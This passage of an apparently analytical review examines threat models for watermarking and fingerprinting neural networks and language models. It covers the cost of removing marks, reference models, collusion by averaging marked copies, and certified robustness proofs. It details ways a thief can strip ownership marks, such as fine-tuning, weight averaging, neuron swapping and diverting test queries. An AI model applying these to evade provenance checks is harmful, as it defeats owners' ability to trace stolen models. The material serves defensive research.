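Transfer learning therefore cost 23% as much as training and counts as fast. It removed nine of the eleven watermarks on ImageNet, but the thief also had all the training images, without their labels, and the $10 excludes the cost of collecting them. The table also gives the times for CIFAR-10 and for embedding a watermark.

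| Task | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training an unmarked model | 1 hour, $0.43 | 100 hours, $43 |
| Transfer learning | About 24 minutes, $0.17 | 23 hours, $10 |
| Embedding the slowest mark | About 12 minutes, $0.09 | A little over 1.6 hours, $0.70 |

On CIFAR-10, the same attack took about 40% of the training time, which would put it in the medium band. Lukas and colleagues assign the bands based on the ImageNet times, so a label such as "fast" may not hold for another model. Attacks that alter the weights generally took much less time than extraction.

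The share leaves out some of the computing behind an attack. Transfer learning starts from a network that somebody else has already trained, and the 23 hours do not include that training. The figure also covers only one attempt, but a thief who cannot check the result might try several attacks or settings. Five rounds of transfer learning would take 115 hours, longer than training from scratch.

Other attacks need little or no training but add to the cost of every answer. The attacks in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* run while the model answers a query. If a thief spends $1 million a year running a stolen model and such an attack adds 5%, its cost as a share of training would be close to zero, but it would add $50,000 a year to the thief's bill for as long as the service ran.

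### Limits on the thief's computing

Uchida and colleagues set no explicit limit on the thief's computing in 2017. They considered fine-tuning the most feasible attack because it saves the thief much of the work of training. At the time, a very deep ImageNet classifier took several weeks to train on the latest graphics processors. Lukas and colleagues count the paper among those that restrict the thief's computing, but the paper only implies this restriction through the attacks it considers.

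Adi and colleagues explicitly limit the thief's running time. They define a mark as hard to remove if anyone who could remove it in a given time and keep the model accurate could also produce an accurate model in that time from any starting point. Removing the mark would then save the thief no time. Their proof covers thieves who have much less time than training takes, but their experiments allowed more, letting the thief fine-tune the model with as many pictures as the original training had used and for as many epochs (passes through the data).

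Lukas and colleagues set no limit on the thief's computing, and record running times only to judge how practical an attack is. They argue that costs as low as $10 or $43 would not deter a motivated thief. They see no theoretical guarantee that removing a watermark is a hard problem. Adding one bit to a cipher key doubles the work of searching for it, but the owner of a marked model has no comparable way to make removal take more computing than a thief can buy.

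The choice of attack can matter more than the size of the computing budget, so a large budget makes a test demanding only if the thief can use it on a suitable attack. Adi and colleagues trained a model with its triggers from the start, and the mark survived fine-tuning almost intact even though the thief could train for as long as the owner had. Lukas and colleagues removed the same kind of mark from a CIFAR-10 model in negligible time, possibly by blurring the queries, which requires no training and which they found effective against this scheme.

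### The same calculation for a language model

The cost of computing may not matter when training costs $43, but large language models cost far more to train. Yao and colleagues cite a figure of about $40 million for GPT-4, while Liu and colleagues give more than $100 million. If removing a mark took 23% of the training cost, as transfer learning did on ImageNet, the thief would need $9.2 million by the first estimate and at least $23 million by the second. A large company could pay that, but most individuals could not. For a model of this size, which thieves the owner has to worry about therefore depends on the computing budget they are assumed to have.

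GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may cost more or less to train. The share is easier to carry over to them than the price. Processing one token during training takes roughly 6N arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights in the model. If the owner trained the model on T tokens and the thief fine-tunes it on D tokens, the thief's share is

6ND / 6NT = D / T.

The size of the model cancels out, so only the two token counts matter.

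Tests of fingerprints use very small values of D. In *KinGuard* (2026), the owner plants a body of knowledge as the fingerprint rather than a single secret answer. The test fine-tunes the marked models for two epochs on each of three public collections of instructions or conversations, with 52,000, 15,000 and 6,000 examples. It uses LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes marked models for 500 and 2,500 steps, each of which updates the weights once after a batch of text.

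The next table shows these budgets as shares of a full training run. It assumes a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, as in the previous section, and counts 500 tokens per example and 32,768 per step. It also assumes that a LoRA token takes as much compute as an ordinary training token, which slightly overstates the compute the thief needs.

| Test | Tokens processed | Share of training | The same share of $40 million |
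|---|---|---|---|
| *KinGuard*, 6,000 examples, two epochs | 6 million | 0.00006% | $24 |
| *KinGuard*, 15,000 examples, two epochs | 15 million | 0.00015% | $60 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, 500 steps | 16 million | 0.00016% | $66 |
| *KinGuard*, 52,000 examples, two epochs | 52 million | 0.00052% | $208 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, 2,500 steps | 82 million | 0.00082% | $328 |
| Transfer learning on ImageNet, for comparison | 2.3 trillion | 23% | $9.2 million |

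The token counts are rough, but even if they were ten times too low, every fingerprint test in the table would use less than 0.01% of the training budget. A thief willing to spend 1% of the training cost, or $400,000, could process about 1,200 times as much text as the 2,500-step test used.

Such a small test gives much stronger evidence when a mark fails than when it survives. Fine-tuning on this scale completely erased Chain&Hash, one of the older fingerprints in the *KinGuard* comparison, so a thief would need hardly any computing to remove it. *KinGuard*'s own fingerprint lasted better and can survive routine fine-tuning, but the test was too small to show what would happen if a thief used a hundred times as much computing.

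### What a few thousand steps cover

Gloaguen and colleagues chose their settings to represent ordinary use. They surveyed research papers and popular models on Hugging Face to find out how people usually modify open models, and they call a mark that survives these changes "durable". A few thousand training steps is reasonable for a customer who wants to adapt a model to a new subject, but it is not an estimate of how much training a thief could do.

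Their marks make the model favour certain words, so that a detector with the key can identify its text by this preference. In one scheme, KGW-D, the owner alters the weights by training the model to imitate a version of itself that favours words from secret lists. The table shows how many of 100 texts, each 200 tokens long, the detector still recognised after someone had fine-tuned a marked Llama-2-7B model. Gloaguen and colleagues set the detector so that it wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts.

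| Fine-tuning | On general web text | On mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 |
| LoRA, 500 steps | 76 | 99 |
| LoRA, 2,500 steps | 52 | 99 |
| All weights, 500 steps | 35 | 75 |
| All weights, 2,500 steps | 22 | 55 |

The number of training steps alone is a poor measure of how severe a test is. When training on web text, 500 steps that changed all the weights damaged the watermark more than 2,500 steps of LoRA. When training on mathematics, 2,500 steps of LoRA did no measurable damage, though Gloaguen and colleagues note that the detector did much worse when the model was writing about mathematics. They conclude that none of the marks they tested is durable.

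That verdict is right for someone who wants to know whether a single text came from the model. A model's owner can collect many texts from one suspect service, so the same result can still count as a success for a model watermark. After the most damaging fine-tuning in the table, the detector recognised 22 texts in 100, compared with about 5 for an unmarked model. If the texts are independent and the 5% rate holds for the suspect model, an unmarked model would produce 22 or more matches in 100 texts less than once in a hundred million tries.

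Longer fine-tuning can still change whether a mark is found to survive. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) tests a mark that some of the parties training a shared model plant through their own data. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the weaker version of the mark, with an effective share of marked data of 3.3%, was still detectable after five further epochs on the same data, but not after more. On a different dataset, OASST1, it was no longer detectable beyond one epoch. If testing had stopped after one epoch, the mark would have appeared to survive on both datasets. With an effective share of 6.6%, the mark remained detectable in every test.

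The owner can also use computing to strengthen a mark. Gloaguen and colleagues marked a small GPT-2 model by training it on about 40 million tokens, then repeated this with about 9 billion, or 225 times as many. They set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts. After 2,500 steps of further training on web text, it flagged 47% of texts from the first model and 63% from the second. After the same number of steps on mathematics, it flagged 48% and 81%. The improvement on web text is small for so much extra computing, and the researchers warn that the longer training would be expensive for larger models.

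In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) write a similar mark directly into the language model's last layer, which avoids retraining the whole model. They report that fine-tuning removes this mark less easily than earlier ones of its kind. This comparison helps an owner choose between schemes, but it does not establish how much computing a thief would need to defeat the best one.

The researchers' own budgets limit what they can test. *VertMark* (2026) proposes a watermark for language models in specialised fields, but reports extraction results only for medicine because the experiments take so much computing. Researchers short of money are most likely to cut extraction experiments, but those results would help owners judge whether a watermark could withstand a well-funded company, for which extraction is a plausible attack.

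### Would a thief who could train a model steal one?

Some researchers defend a limit on the thief's resources by arguing that anyone with more would not need to steal. Yao and colleagues use this argument to justify assuming that the thief has limited computing. Lukas and colleagues reject limits on computing but make the same argument about labelled data, which they cap at a third of the training set. *SEW* leaves extraction out of its tests, partly on the grounds that a thief with the data and computing it requires would be more likely to develop a model than to risk legal trouble.

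The argument needs three premises:

1. The thief wants only what the model can do, so an equally good model would serve just as well.
2. A thief with enough of the resource in question can train such a model.
3. A thief who can train one would rather do so than steal.

The premise about motive is often true, but Boenisch mentions a thief who wants the weights to prepare attacks on the original model. For that thief, even a good independently trained model might be a poor substitute. Other thieves want to avoid paying for each query, and an equally good model of their own would be enough for them.

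The premise about ability treats computing as if it could replace the other resources a thief needs. A thief with enough processors may still lack a carefully chosen training set, staff who know how to use it, or the months that a project may take. Yao and colleagues partly avoid this objection by giving their thief the original training data, but that thief might still lack the skill or the time. A thief who has labelled data also still needs computing, though for the classifiers in the study by Lukas and colleagues, computing was so cheap that labels were a more plausible obstacle.

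Each of the two papers assumes that the thief has the resource the other considers unrealistic for a thief to have. Adi and colleagues allowed ample amounts of both resources in their experiments, so they tested a thief that neither paper would consider realistic.

The premise about preference confuses what a thief can afford with what is cheapest. Let B be the full cost of building an equal model, including data, staff and delay as well as computing. Let S be the cost of obtaining a copy, R the cost of removing the mark, and L the expected loss from being caught. A thief who cares only about cost will steal if

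S + R + L < B, or equivalently R < B − S − L.

The thief's wealth does not change this comparison. With the ImageNet figures, removing the mark instead of training a model saves $33 in computing, which would hardly justify the risk of a lawsuit. If removal again cost 23% as much as training, a thief who stole a $40 million model would save $30.8 million. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for a small classifier with public training data, but much weaker for an expensive language model.

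The inequality also limits the thief's total spending, not the amount of any one resource. Suppose a model cost $40 million in computing and $20 million in data and staff, and that obtaining a copy and the risk of being caught together cost the thief $5 million. Removal would be worthwhile at any price below

$60 million − $5 million = $55 million.

A thief with plenty of processors but no suitable data might therefore rationally use more computing to remove the mark than the owner used to train the model. Such a case may be rare, but the argument does not rule it out. The argument does support an upper limit on R somewhere near the full cost of building the model, which is more than 100,000 times the cost of the fine-tuning tests in the earlier table.

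*Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to people who save money by training models on text from a language model. If that text carries a mark, the new model may inherit it. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning on real data greatly weakened the mark and usually left the model about as useful. The paper argues that collecting real data could cancel the savings, but someone who needed only a small set to remove the mark would keep most of them.

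### Who copies models

The few documented cases involve people with very different resources. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* describes Miqu, the language model leaked in 2024, as an internal model that its owner had shared privately with early users. An anonymous user posted it. Leaking a file takes almost no computing, and afterwards anyone with a suitable machine could run the model, even if they could not have trained one.

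In the same year, the developers of Llama3-V released a model derived from another group's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper attribution. Other people compared the two models' answers, and the scrutiny that followed led to Llama3-V's withdrawal. The developers evidently had not hidden its origin well enough, perhaps because they lacked the resources or because they did not expect anyone to check.

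The three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused in 2026 are much better equipped. If the accusation is correct, they copied a model even though they could train their own, which contradicts the premise that a capable developer would rather not steal. They would also have had far more material than the thief has in the fingerprint tests. The alleged 16 million exchanges average more than 5 million per laboratory, about 100 times the largest set of examples in the *KinGuard* test.

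These cases cannot show how common each kind of thief is. A copy becomes known when someone recognises it, or when the model's owner confirms a leak or notices suspicious queries. A thief who used enough computing to remove every sign of a model's origin would probably not appear in the record, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that thieves don't have that much computing.

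## Access to other models and to other marked copies

A thief can save data and computation by starting from a model that somebody else trained, but few watermarking papers state which other models the thief may use. The thief might have a public pretrained network, another model that performs as well as the stolen one, an unmarked earlier version of the stolen model, or copies that the owner marked for other people.

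### A public pretrained model

Lukas and colleagues list computing, data and pretrained models as separate requirements for an attack. Earlier work had not used transfer learning to remove watermarks, although it was a standard way to train image classifiers, so those studies had tested only thieves without a pretrained network. Lukas and colleagues consider that limit unrealistic because websites such as Model Zoo give trained networks away.

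The early layers of an image network detect simple features that are useful for many tasks. A thief who starts with these layers already trained only has to train the network on what is specific to the stolen model's task, and can leave the early layers fixed. On ImageNet this saved time but no data, and the thief still needed half a million pictures. A better starting network might reduce that number. Lukas and colleagues cite work in which a network pretrained on up to 300 million images learned ImageNet from as few as ten examples per class, or 10,000 pictures. They did not test whether a thief with that network could remove a watermark.

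Starting from a pretrained network can also change which marks survive extraction. The Entangled mark survived extraction into an untrained network on both datasets, but not into a pretrained one (transfer learning). Lukas and colleagues suggest that the mark is in the simple features, which a pretrained network already has but an untrained network must learn from the marked model's answers. On ImageNet, Frontier Stitching followed the same pattern, while the Noise mark survived transfer learning but not extraction into an untrained network. Testing only one kind of extraction would therefore make some of these marks look robust even though the other kind removes them.

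### A rival model of equal quality

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* assumes the thief has no other language model as good as the stolen one. This assumption rules out rephrasing, in which the thief uses a second model to reword the stolen model's answers and disrupt a planted response. According to the paper, needing an equally good model to rephrase answers "defeats the purpose of stealing" one.

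Whether the assumption holds depends on which model the thief has stolen. It is doubtful for the small models in the paper's own tests, since several developers give away models of similar size. It is more plausible for a model that is clearly ahead of every public one, but only until a public model catches up. By then, the stolen model is worth less, so the assumption tends to fail when the owner has less to lose. A public model may also catch up in one field, such as programming, while still lagging in another.

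The argument about rephrasing is weaker, because rewording a correct answer can take less ability than finding it. A less capable model might introduce errors into a proof or a program but reword ordinary prose well. The fingerprint might also survive rephrasing if the owner looks for a particular word and the second model keeps it.

The assumption also permits the thief to use a weaker model for some of the queries. Suppose the thief diverts the 2% of ordinary queries that look most like ownership tests to a model that is 80% as useful as the stolen one. The service would keep

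0.98 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 99.6%

of its usefulness. These numbers are invented, and the thief would still have to recognise the owner's queries. But they show that a claim of robustness should specify how good a second model the thief may have, instead of ruling out only an equal one.

### An unmarked earlier version

Riaño and colleagues assume that the thief does not have the model from just before it was marked. If the thief compares the marked model with any other unmarked model, differences from ordinary training make the changes that carry the mark harder to find.

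In one test, a public model was trained privately for 400 steps and marked, and the attacker was given various unmarked models as references. The attack used each reference to undo a chosen share of the differences between it and the marked model. The table shows averages over five keys. Before the attack, the watermark accuracy was 88.1% and the task loss, a measure of error, was 4.428.

| Thief's reference | Share of weights restored | Watermark accuracy | Task loss |
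|---|---|---|---|
| Public starting model | 0.1% | 84.4% | 4.496 |
| Public starting model | 1% | 83.1% | 4.593 |
| Public starting model | 5% | 79.4% | 4.914 |
| Similar model, same training text | 0.1% | 83.1% | 4.427 |
| Similar model, same training text | 1% | 75.6% | 4.425 |
| Similar model, different training text | 0.1% | 83.7% | 4.425 |
| Similar model, different training text | 1% | 78.1% | 4.414 |
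| Similar model, different training text | 5% | 72.5% | 4.414 |
| Exact model before marking | 0.1% | 75.0% | 4.430 |
| Exact model before marking | 1% | 71.3% | 4.433 |

The exact model was the most efficient reference, and Riaño and colleagues conclude that it has to stay private. But their results suggest that keeping it private is not enough, because using a similar model trained on different text as the reference reduced watermark accuracy to 72.5% without making the stolen model worse. If the owner built on a public model, a thief could produce such a reference by fine-tuning the same public model on other text.

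Whether these attacks succeeded depends on the threshold. The paper's rule for its largest model requires 51 of 64 bits (79.7%), and the averages for both the exact and the similar models fall below that. Its rule for smaller models requires only 22 of 32 bits (68.8%), which the mark inside the network would meet in every row. The paper reports averages for this experiment, not how many of the five marked models would still pass.

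The assumption that a thief has no unmarked copy fails completely when an owner marks a public model without first training it further, because anyone can download the original. Many experiments work this way for convenience. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted up to 24,576 fingerprints in Meta's public Llama-3.1-8B. Using a public model is still a reasonable way to measure how many fingerprints a model can hold.

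An owner who fine-tunes a public model before marking it is better protected, because the exact unmarked version stays private. Riaño and colleagues expect longer private training to make the public model less useful to a thief, and they describe their 400-step test as an easy case for the attacker. A thief could still get an unmarked version if the owner released one before adopting watermarks, or if an employee leaks a saved copy. Training the mark in from the start, as Adi and colleagues did, avoids creating an exact unmarked version that could leak.

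### Copies marked for different recipients

An owner who supplies a model to several customers can mark each copy differently to find out who leaked it. But customers who work together can then compare their copies, which may differ only in their marks. A single thief might also obtain two copies by posing as two customers.

The simplest form of collusion is to average the weights of two marked copies. Suppose each copy has eight marked positions, each carrying +1 or −1, and the copies have opposite signs at four of them.

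| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Copy B | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Averaging the copies cancels the mark at four of the eight positions, leaving zeros there. If the owner's test assigns each zero a random sign, it gets two of those four positions right on average, so the merged model matches each copy at 4 + 2 = 6 positions out of 8, or 75%.

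Experiments on image generators give almost the same figure. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, averaged copies that carried random 48-bit marks. The next table shows how closely the merged model's mark matched each colluder's under three existing schemes. The last column gives the match calculated by assuming that each bit takes the value found in most colluders' marks, with ties broken at random.

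| Colluders | Measured match | Calculated match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75–77% | 75% |
| 3 | 72–76% | 75% |
| 5 | 67–69% | 69% |
| 10 | 61–64% | 62% |
| 20 | 56–58% | 59% |

The merged models still produced good images, but even two colluders brought the average match well below the threshold of 41 bits, or 85%. An owner could lower the threshold, but with enough customers, some innocent ones would then pass it by chance. A random 48-bit mark matches at least 36 bits, or 75%, about once in 2,800 tries. With 10,000 customers, three or four innocent ones would match as well as the average colluder.

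Testing many images might help identify a colluder. At a threshold that wrongly matched one image in 10,000, 41% to 53% of the merged models' images still matched a given colluder under these schemes. If every merged model matched at this average rate, 100 images would be more than enough to identify the colluder. But the average could be the same if some merged models nearly always matched and others almost never did.

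### Designing marks to expose colluders

Owners can choose overlapping marks so that, when colluders average their copies, the part of the mark that survives identifies the group. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) gives an example with seven positions, in which two copies differ at four and the three that survive averaging form a pattern that fits only that pair. In tests with 31 users, the method identified every colluder in groups of up to five, with no false accusations, even though the colluders knew the method and the marked layers. In larger groups, the detection rate eventually fell to 19.35%. DeepMarks is also one of the eleven schemes that Lukas and colleagues defeated in 2021, so a thief with one copy could remove its mark without colluding.

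*Robust Retraining-free GAN Fingerprinting via Personalized Normalization* (2023) similarly suggests using some bits of a 128-bit mark for error correction or for codes that trace colluders. Fei and colleagues object that existing marks may be too short for this, and that such codes identify the colluders only after they have made the merged model.

Language models allow another form of collusion, in which the thieves keep their copies separate and compare the answers. If every copy has different fingerprints, a disagreement can reveal the owner's test. Nasery and colleagues therefore put each fingerprint into a random selection of copies. They simulated three colluders among 2,048 copies, with a 24.3% chance that any given copy received any given fingerprint. With 2,048 fingerprints in total, each copy carries about 500, and the number that all three colluders share is about

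2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29.

The colluders cannot find these 29 by comparing answers, because all three copies give the same response. An innocent customer's copy would contain only about 7 of them, which distinguishes it from the colluders' copies. Detection was nearly perfect with more than 2,048 fingerprints, whether the colluders followed the majority answer, followed the minority answer, refused to answer when the copies disagreed, or used the best strategy the researchers could derive.

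The paper also proves that enough fingerprints will identify at least one colluder, provided that the group gives the shared answer whenever all its models agree. Adding an unmarked model of similar quality to the group would undermine this guarantee, because that model would disagree with the marked copies even on the fingerprints they share, and the whole group would never agree on a fingerprint.

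The number of fingerprints in the proof also rises steeply with the number of colluders, by a factor of about 25 from three to four. Nasery and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, because running several copies for every query multiplies the colluders' costs. That argument applies to thieves who compare answers, but thieves who average the weights end up with a single model that costs no more to run than the original.

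*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) makes every pair of copies share at least two fingerprints. This takes at least N(N − 1) fingerprints for N copies, which is 90 for ten copies but about 4.2 million for 2,048. Two shared fingerprints also leave little margin if the colluders fine-tune their models.

### Merging copies that carry trigger sets

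The effect of averaging copies is harder to predict when the mark is in a model's behaviour. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Twenty participants received copies with the same 250 trigger inputs but different assigned labels. With ordinary trigger training, the owner could identify a single leaker but not participants who had averaged their copies, because the merged network often gave labels that had not been assigned to any of those participants.

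An earlier paper on small networks, *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024), avoided missed detections with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that dropout did not work for this on larger networks. They instead simulated collusion while marking the copies, and trained each pair of copies so that the average of the two would still give a label belonging to one of them.

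At the end of training, this method missed no groups of two or five colluders on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it missed no pairs, but it missed 54% of the groups of five. Colluders escaped much more often if they had kept copies from earlier in training. On CIFAR-10, copies from round 250 were 86.5% accurate, compared with 87.6% at round 1,500. Every pair with these older copies escaped when the owner used the final triggers. Using the triggers from round 250 reduced the share that escaped to 63%, so an owner should keep old trigger sets. The result also shows that an earlier version can help a thief even if it is marked.

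### Making the copies incompatible

Fei and colleagues ruin the merged model instead of preserving the mark. They rearrange and rescale some of each copy's weights in a way that leaves that copy's images unchanged but makes the copies incompatible with one another. Averaging two protected copies raised the FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, from about 24 to 80. The merged model still matched each colluder at only about 75% of the bits, but its images were too poor to be useful. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) also reports a large loss of image quality when two users average their weights.

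This protection depends on the colluders merging the copies as they are. Fei and colleagues tested four ways of merging, all of which combine the weights position by position without first lining up the copies. Riaño and colleagues showed that an owner can match the rearranged parts of a network by comparing how they respond to ordinary inputs. The matching took about 13 seconds for 128 channels. Colluders who knew the scheme might be able to match the parts of their own copies this way, but they would also have to undo the rescaling and sign changes.

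## Proofs of robustness and the thieves they cover

Tests of a watermark cover only the attacks that researchers tried, so a new attack, or an old one with better settings, may still remove a mark that passed them. A proof starts from a stated class of thieves and shows that none of them can succeed, even with attacks that nobody has invented yet. It gives no assurance about thieves outside the class, so its value depends on which thieves the class includes. Some proofs assume a limit on how far the thief changes the weights, while others assume a limit on what the thief knows about the unmarked model.

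### A guarantee within a radius

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) proves a robustness guarantee for trigger sets. It treats a network's weights θ as one long list of numbers and measures the thief's change δ by its Euclidean length, ‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The guarantee holds as long as this length is less than a radius R.

Nobody can check every possible change to a large network. According to Bansal and colleagues, an earlier method by Goldberger and colleagues could find the smallest change that removes a watermark, but only in a network with 150 hidden neurons. Bansal and colleagues instead used randomised smoothing, which other researchers had developed to protect classifiers against manipulated images. The owner makes many copies of the suspect model, adds random noise to every weight, and bases the test on the copies'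 median watermark accuracy. A small change to the weights can't move this median far, because the noisy copies of the changed model closely resemble those of the original.

Let h(θ; p) be the watermark accuracy at percentile p among the noisy copies of θ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Then

h(θ + δ; 50%) ≥ h(θ; Φ(−R/σ)) for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 1 and R = 1, Φ(−1) is about 16%. So if 84% of the marked model's noisy copies give the assigned label for at least 51 triggers in 100, the median for the thief's model will also be at least 51.

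For a CIFAR-10 classifier whose triggers had text printed over them, the guarantee covered all the triggers at a radius of 0.6 but only 5% at 1.2. The owner estimates the percentiles from 10,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Training the model to tolerate the noise lowered its accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%.

The guarantee applies to every possible change within the radius, so it covers even a thief who has the key, all the training data and unlimited computing power, which is more than most threat models assume.

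Jiang, Fang and Gong (2023), in *IPCert*, enlarged the radius by letting the noisy copies vote on each trigger separately. If the winning label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, no change shorter than

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result of the vote. On CIFAR-10 this guaranteed every trigger up to a radius of 1.25.

### How far ordinary training moves the weights

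Jiang and colleagues also measured how far common attacks move the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The last three rows of the table cover an ordinary trigger set, like that of Adi and colleagues, which has no guarantee. Distillation here means training the stolen model further on its own original answers.

| Change to the model | Length of the change | Triggers that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Any change, median test | Below 0.6 | 100%, guaranteed |
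| Any change, voting test | Below 1.25 | 100%, guaranteed |
| Change chosen by a thief who has the trigger set | 2 | Almost none |
| Distillation, 50 epochs | 15.08 | 80% |
| Fine-tuning, 50 epochs | 15.76 | 61% |

Bansal and colleagues found that one epoch of fine-tuning moved the weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) and by 19.93 at a rate ten times as high. The second distance is more than twelve times what the larger guarantee allows. A thief would move the weights beyond a radius of 1 after about a third of an epoch at the lower rate and about a twentieth at the higher rate.

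Adding more noise enlarges the radius, but not nearly enough. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies gave the right label, the statistical method in *IPCert* could guarantee a radius of only about 3.1σ. Covering a change of 15.76 would take σ ≈ 5, but Bansal and colleagues could not train a model even at σ = 1.5 with their usual settings. Covering the same change at σ = 1 would take over 10⁵⁵ noisy copies.

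Bansal and colleagues found a change of length 1.8 that cut a model's accuracy to 8.4%, no better than guessing, and they argue that a larger radius would therefore be meaningless. But not every change that long ruins a model, and a thief will avoid the ones that do. The fine-tuned model in the table had moved almost nine times as far and was 92% accurate. The problem is that a radius large enough to include fine-tuned copies also includes ruined models, and an owner can hardly expect those to keep the mark.

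A watermark can survive changes beyond the certified radius, but the evidence for this is again limited to the attacks that researchers have tried. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the median test still found all the triggers, while ordinary queries to the same kind of model found only about 10%. The guarantee applies only to the median test, for which the owner needs the suspect model's weights. A harsher form of distillation reduced the result of that test to zero on all three datasets.

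The way researchers measure distance also matters. The classifiers in both studies have about 11 million weights. If a thief changed all of them equally, a Euclidean radius of 1 would allow each weight to move by only

1 / √11,000,000 ≈ 0.0003.

Storing a model at lower precision changes most weights slightly, so a limit on the largest change to any one weight would describe it better. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing*, proved guarantees for a family of distance measures that includes this one. The radius within which their guarantees hold does not depend on the number of weights, so the approach suits large networks better, but it still limits how far the thief can move the weights rather than the thief's resources.

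### Why distance does not measure effort

Bansal and colleagues call their distance-limited thief "not a completely realistic threat model", but suggest that the distance the weights move can serve as a rough measure of the computing the thief uses. If the learning rate is r and no gradient is longer than L, each training step moves the weights by at most rL, so moving them beyond radius R takes at least R/(rL) steps. However, the thief chooses the learning rate, and some changes to the weights require no training.

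Suppose two neurons in the same layer have incoming weights a and b, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Swapping the neurons changes the weights by

√(‖b − a‖² + ‖a − b‖²) = √(2 + 2) = 2,

which is already outside both guarantees in the table, even before the matching swap in the next layer. The model's answers stay the same, and the thief has used no data and almost no computing.

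Such a swap does not harm a trigger set. It also leaves the median test's result unchanged, because the noise is applied to all weights in the same way. But the swap can defeat a mark that the owner reads from fixed positions, as the experiments on disguised weights showed. Rescaling some weights and compensating elsewhere also preserves the model's answers, but this changes the effect of fixed-size noise, so the median test might fail.

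An owner can use these equivalent arrangements to carry a mark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes such a scheme for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and reports "close-to-perfect robustness" to fine-tuning and lower-precision storage. The scheme still depends on the thief's limited knowledge. A thief who identified all the equivalences could erase the owner's signature, although the owner might still recognise the model as a copy.

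Extraction is also outside the guarantees, because the thief starts from new weights that may be far from the marked ones. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their mark does not resist extraction into an untrained network. Extraction, which can take a great deal of data and computing, and neuron swapping, which takes almost none, both fall outside the radius. A thief who has the trigger set may need to move the weights only slightly to remove an ordinary mark. How far an attack moves the weights is therefore a poor guide to which thieves an owner should worry about.

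### A guarantee based on what the thief does not know

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, limit the thief's knowledge instead. Their watermark is for language models whose owners publish the weights, and the owner can detect it in the model's text. Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A bias in the last layer is a fixed amount added to one token's score in every context. For each token t, the owner draws a random number Δₜ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and adds it to that token's bias. The list of these numbers is the key.

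A token whose bias rises by 0.5 becomes about e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely. To test a text, the owner adds up the values of Δₜ for the distinct tokens in it. If the model chose among many equally likely tokens, the values of the chosen tokens would average ε². With ε = 0.5 and 100 distinct tokens, marked text would score about 25, while unmarked text would score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Real text is more predictable, so the difference is smaller.

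The thief sees the marked biases but not the original ones. The proof assumes that, from the thief's point of view, each original bias follows a normal distribution centred on the marked value, with standard deviation ε. The thief therefore has no reason to think the owner raised a particular bias rather than lowered it.

Let v be the list of differences between the original and marked biases, and let u be the thief's change. An owner who can inspect the weights calculates

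(v − u) · v = ‖v‖² − u · v,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For a vocabulary of n tokens, ‖v‖² is about ε²n. Because the thief doesn't know v, the product u · v is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation ε‖u‖.

With n = 50,000 and ε = 0.5, the mark has a length of ε√n ≈ 112 and gives a score of about 12,500. A thief's change of the same length would typically shift the score by only 56. Even with a lucky draw of three standard deviations, halving the score would take a change about 4,200 long, or 37 times the length of the mark. The length of the mark grows with √n, while the change needed to remove it grows almost as fast as n. The theorem measures loss of quality by distance from the original biases, so the effect on the text has to be tested by experiment.

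The proof for detection from text also requires that the text contain enough distinct tokens and that the model chose enough of them from several plausible options. It assumes the thief changes only the biases in the last layer. Christ and colleagues argue informally that changing other weights should fail too. If a thief could make a good unmarked model that way, the thief could use it to learn how to succeed by changing only the marked model's biases, which the proof rules out. They leave a formal version of the argument to future work.

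The argument has a gap, because there may be no setting of the biases that imitates the thief's new model. A bias changes a token's score by the same amount in every context, while other weights can change it by different amounts in different contexts. The thief may also know more than the proof assumes, since word frequencies in ordinary text give clues about which tokens the marked model overuses.

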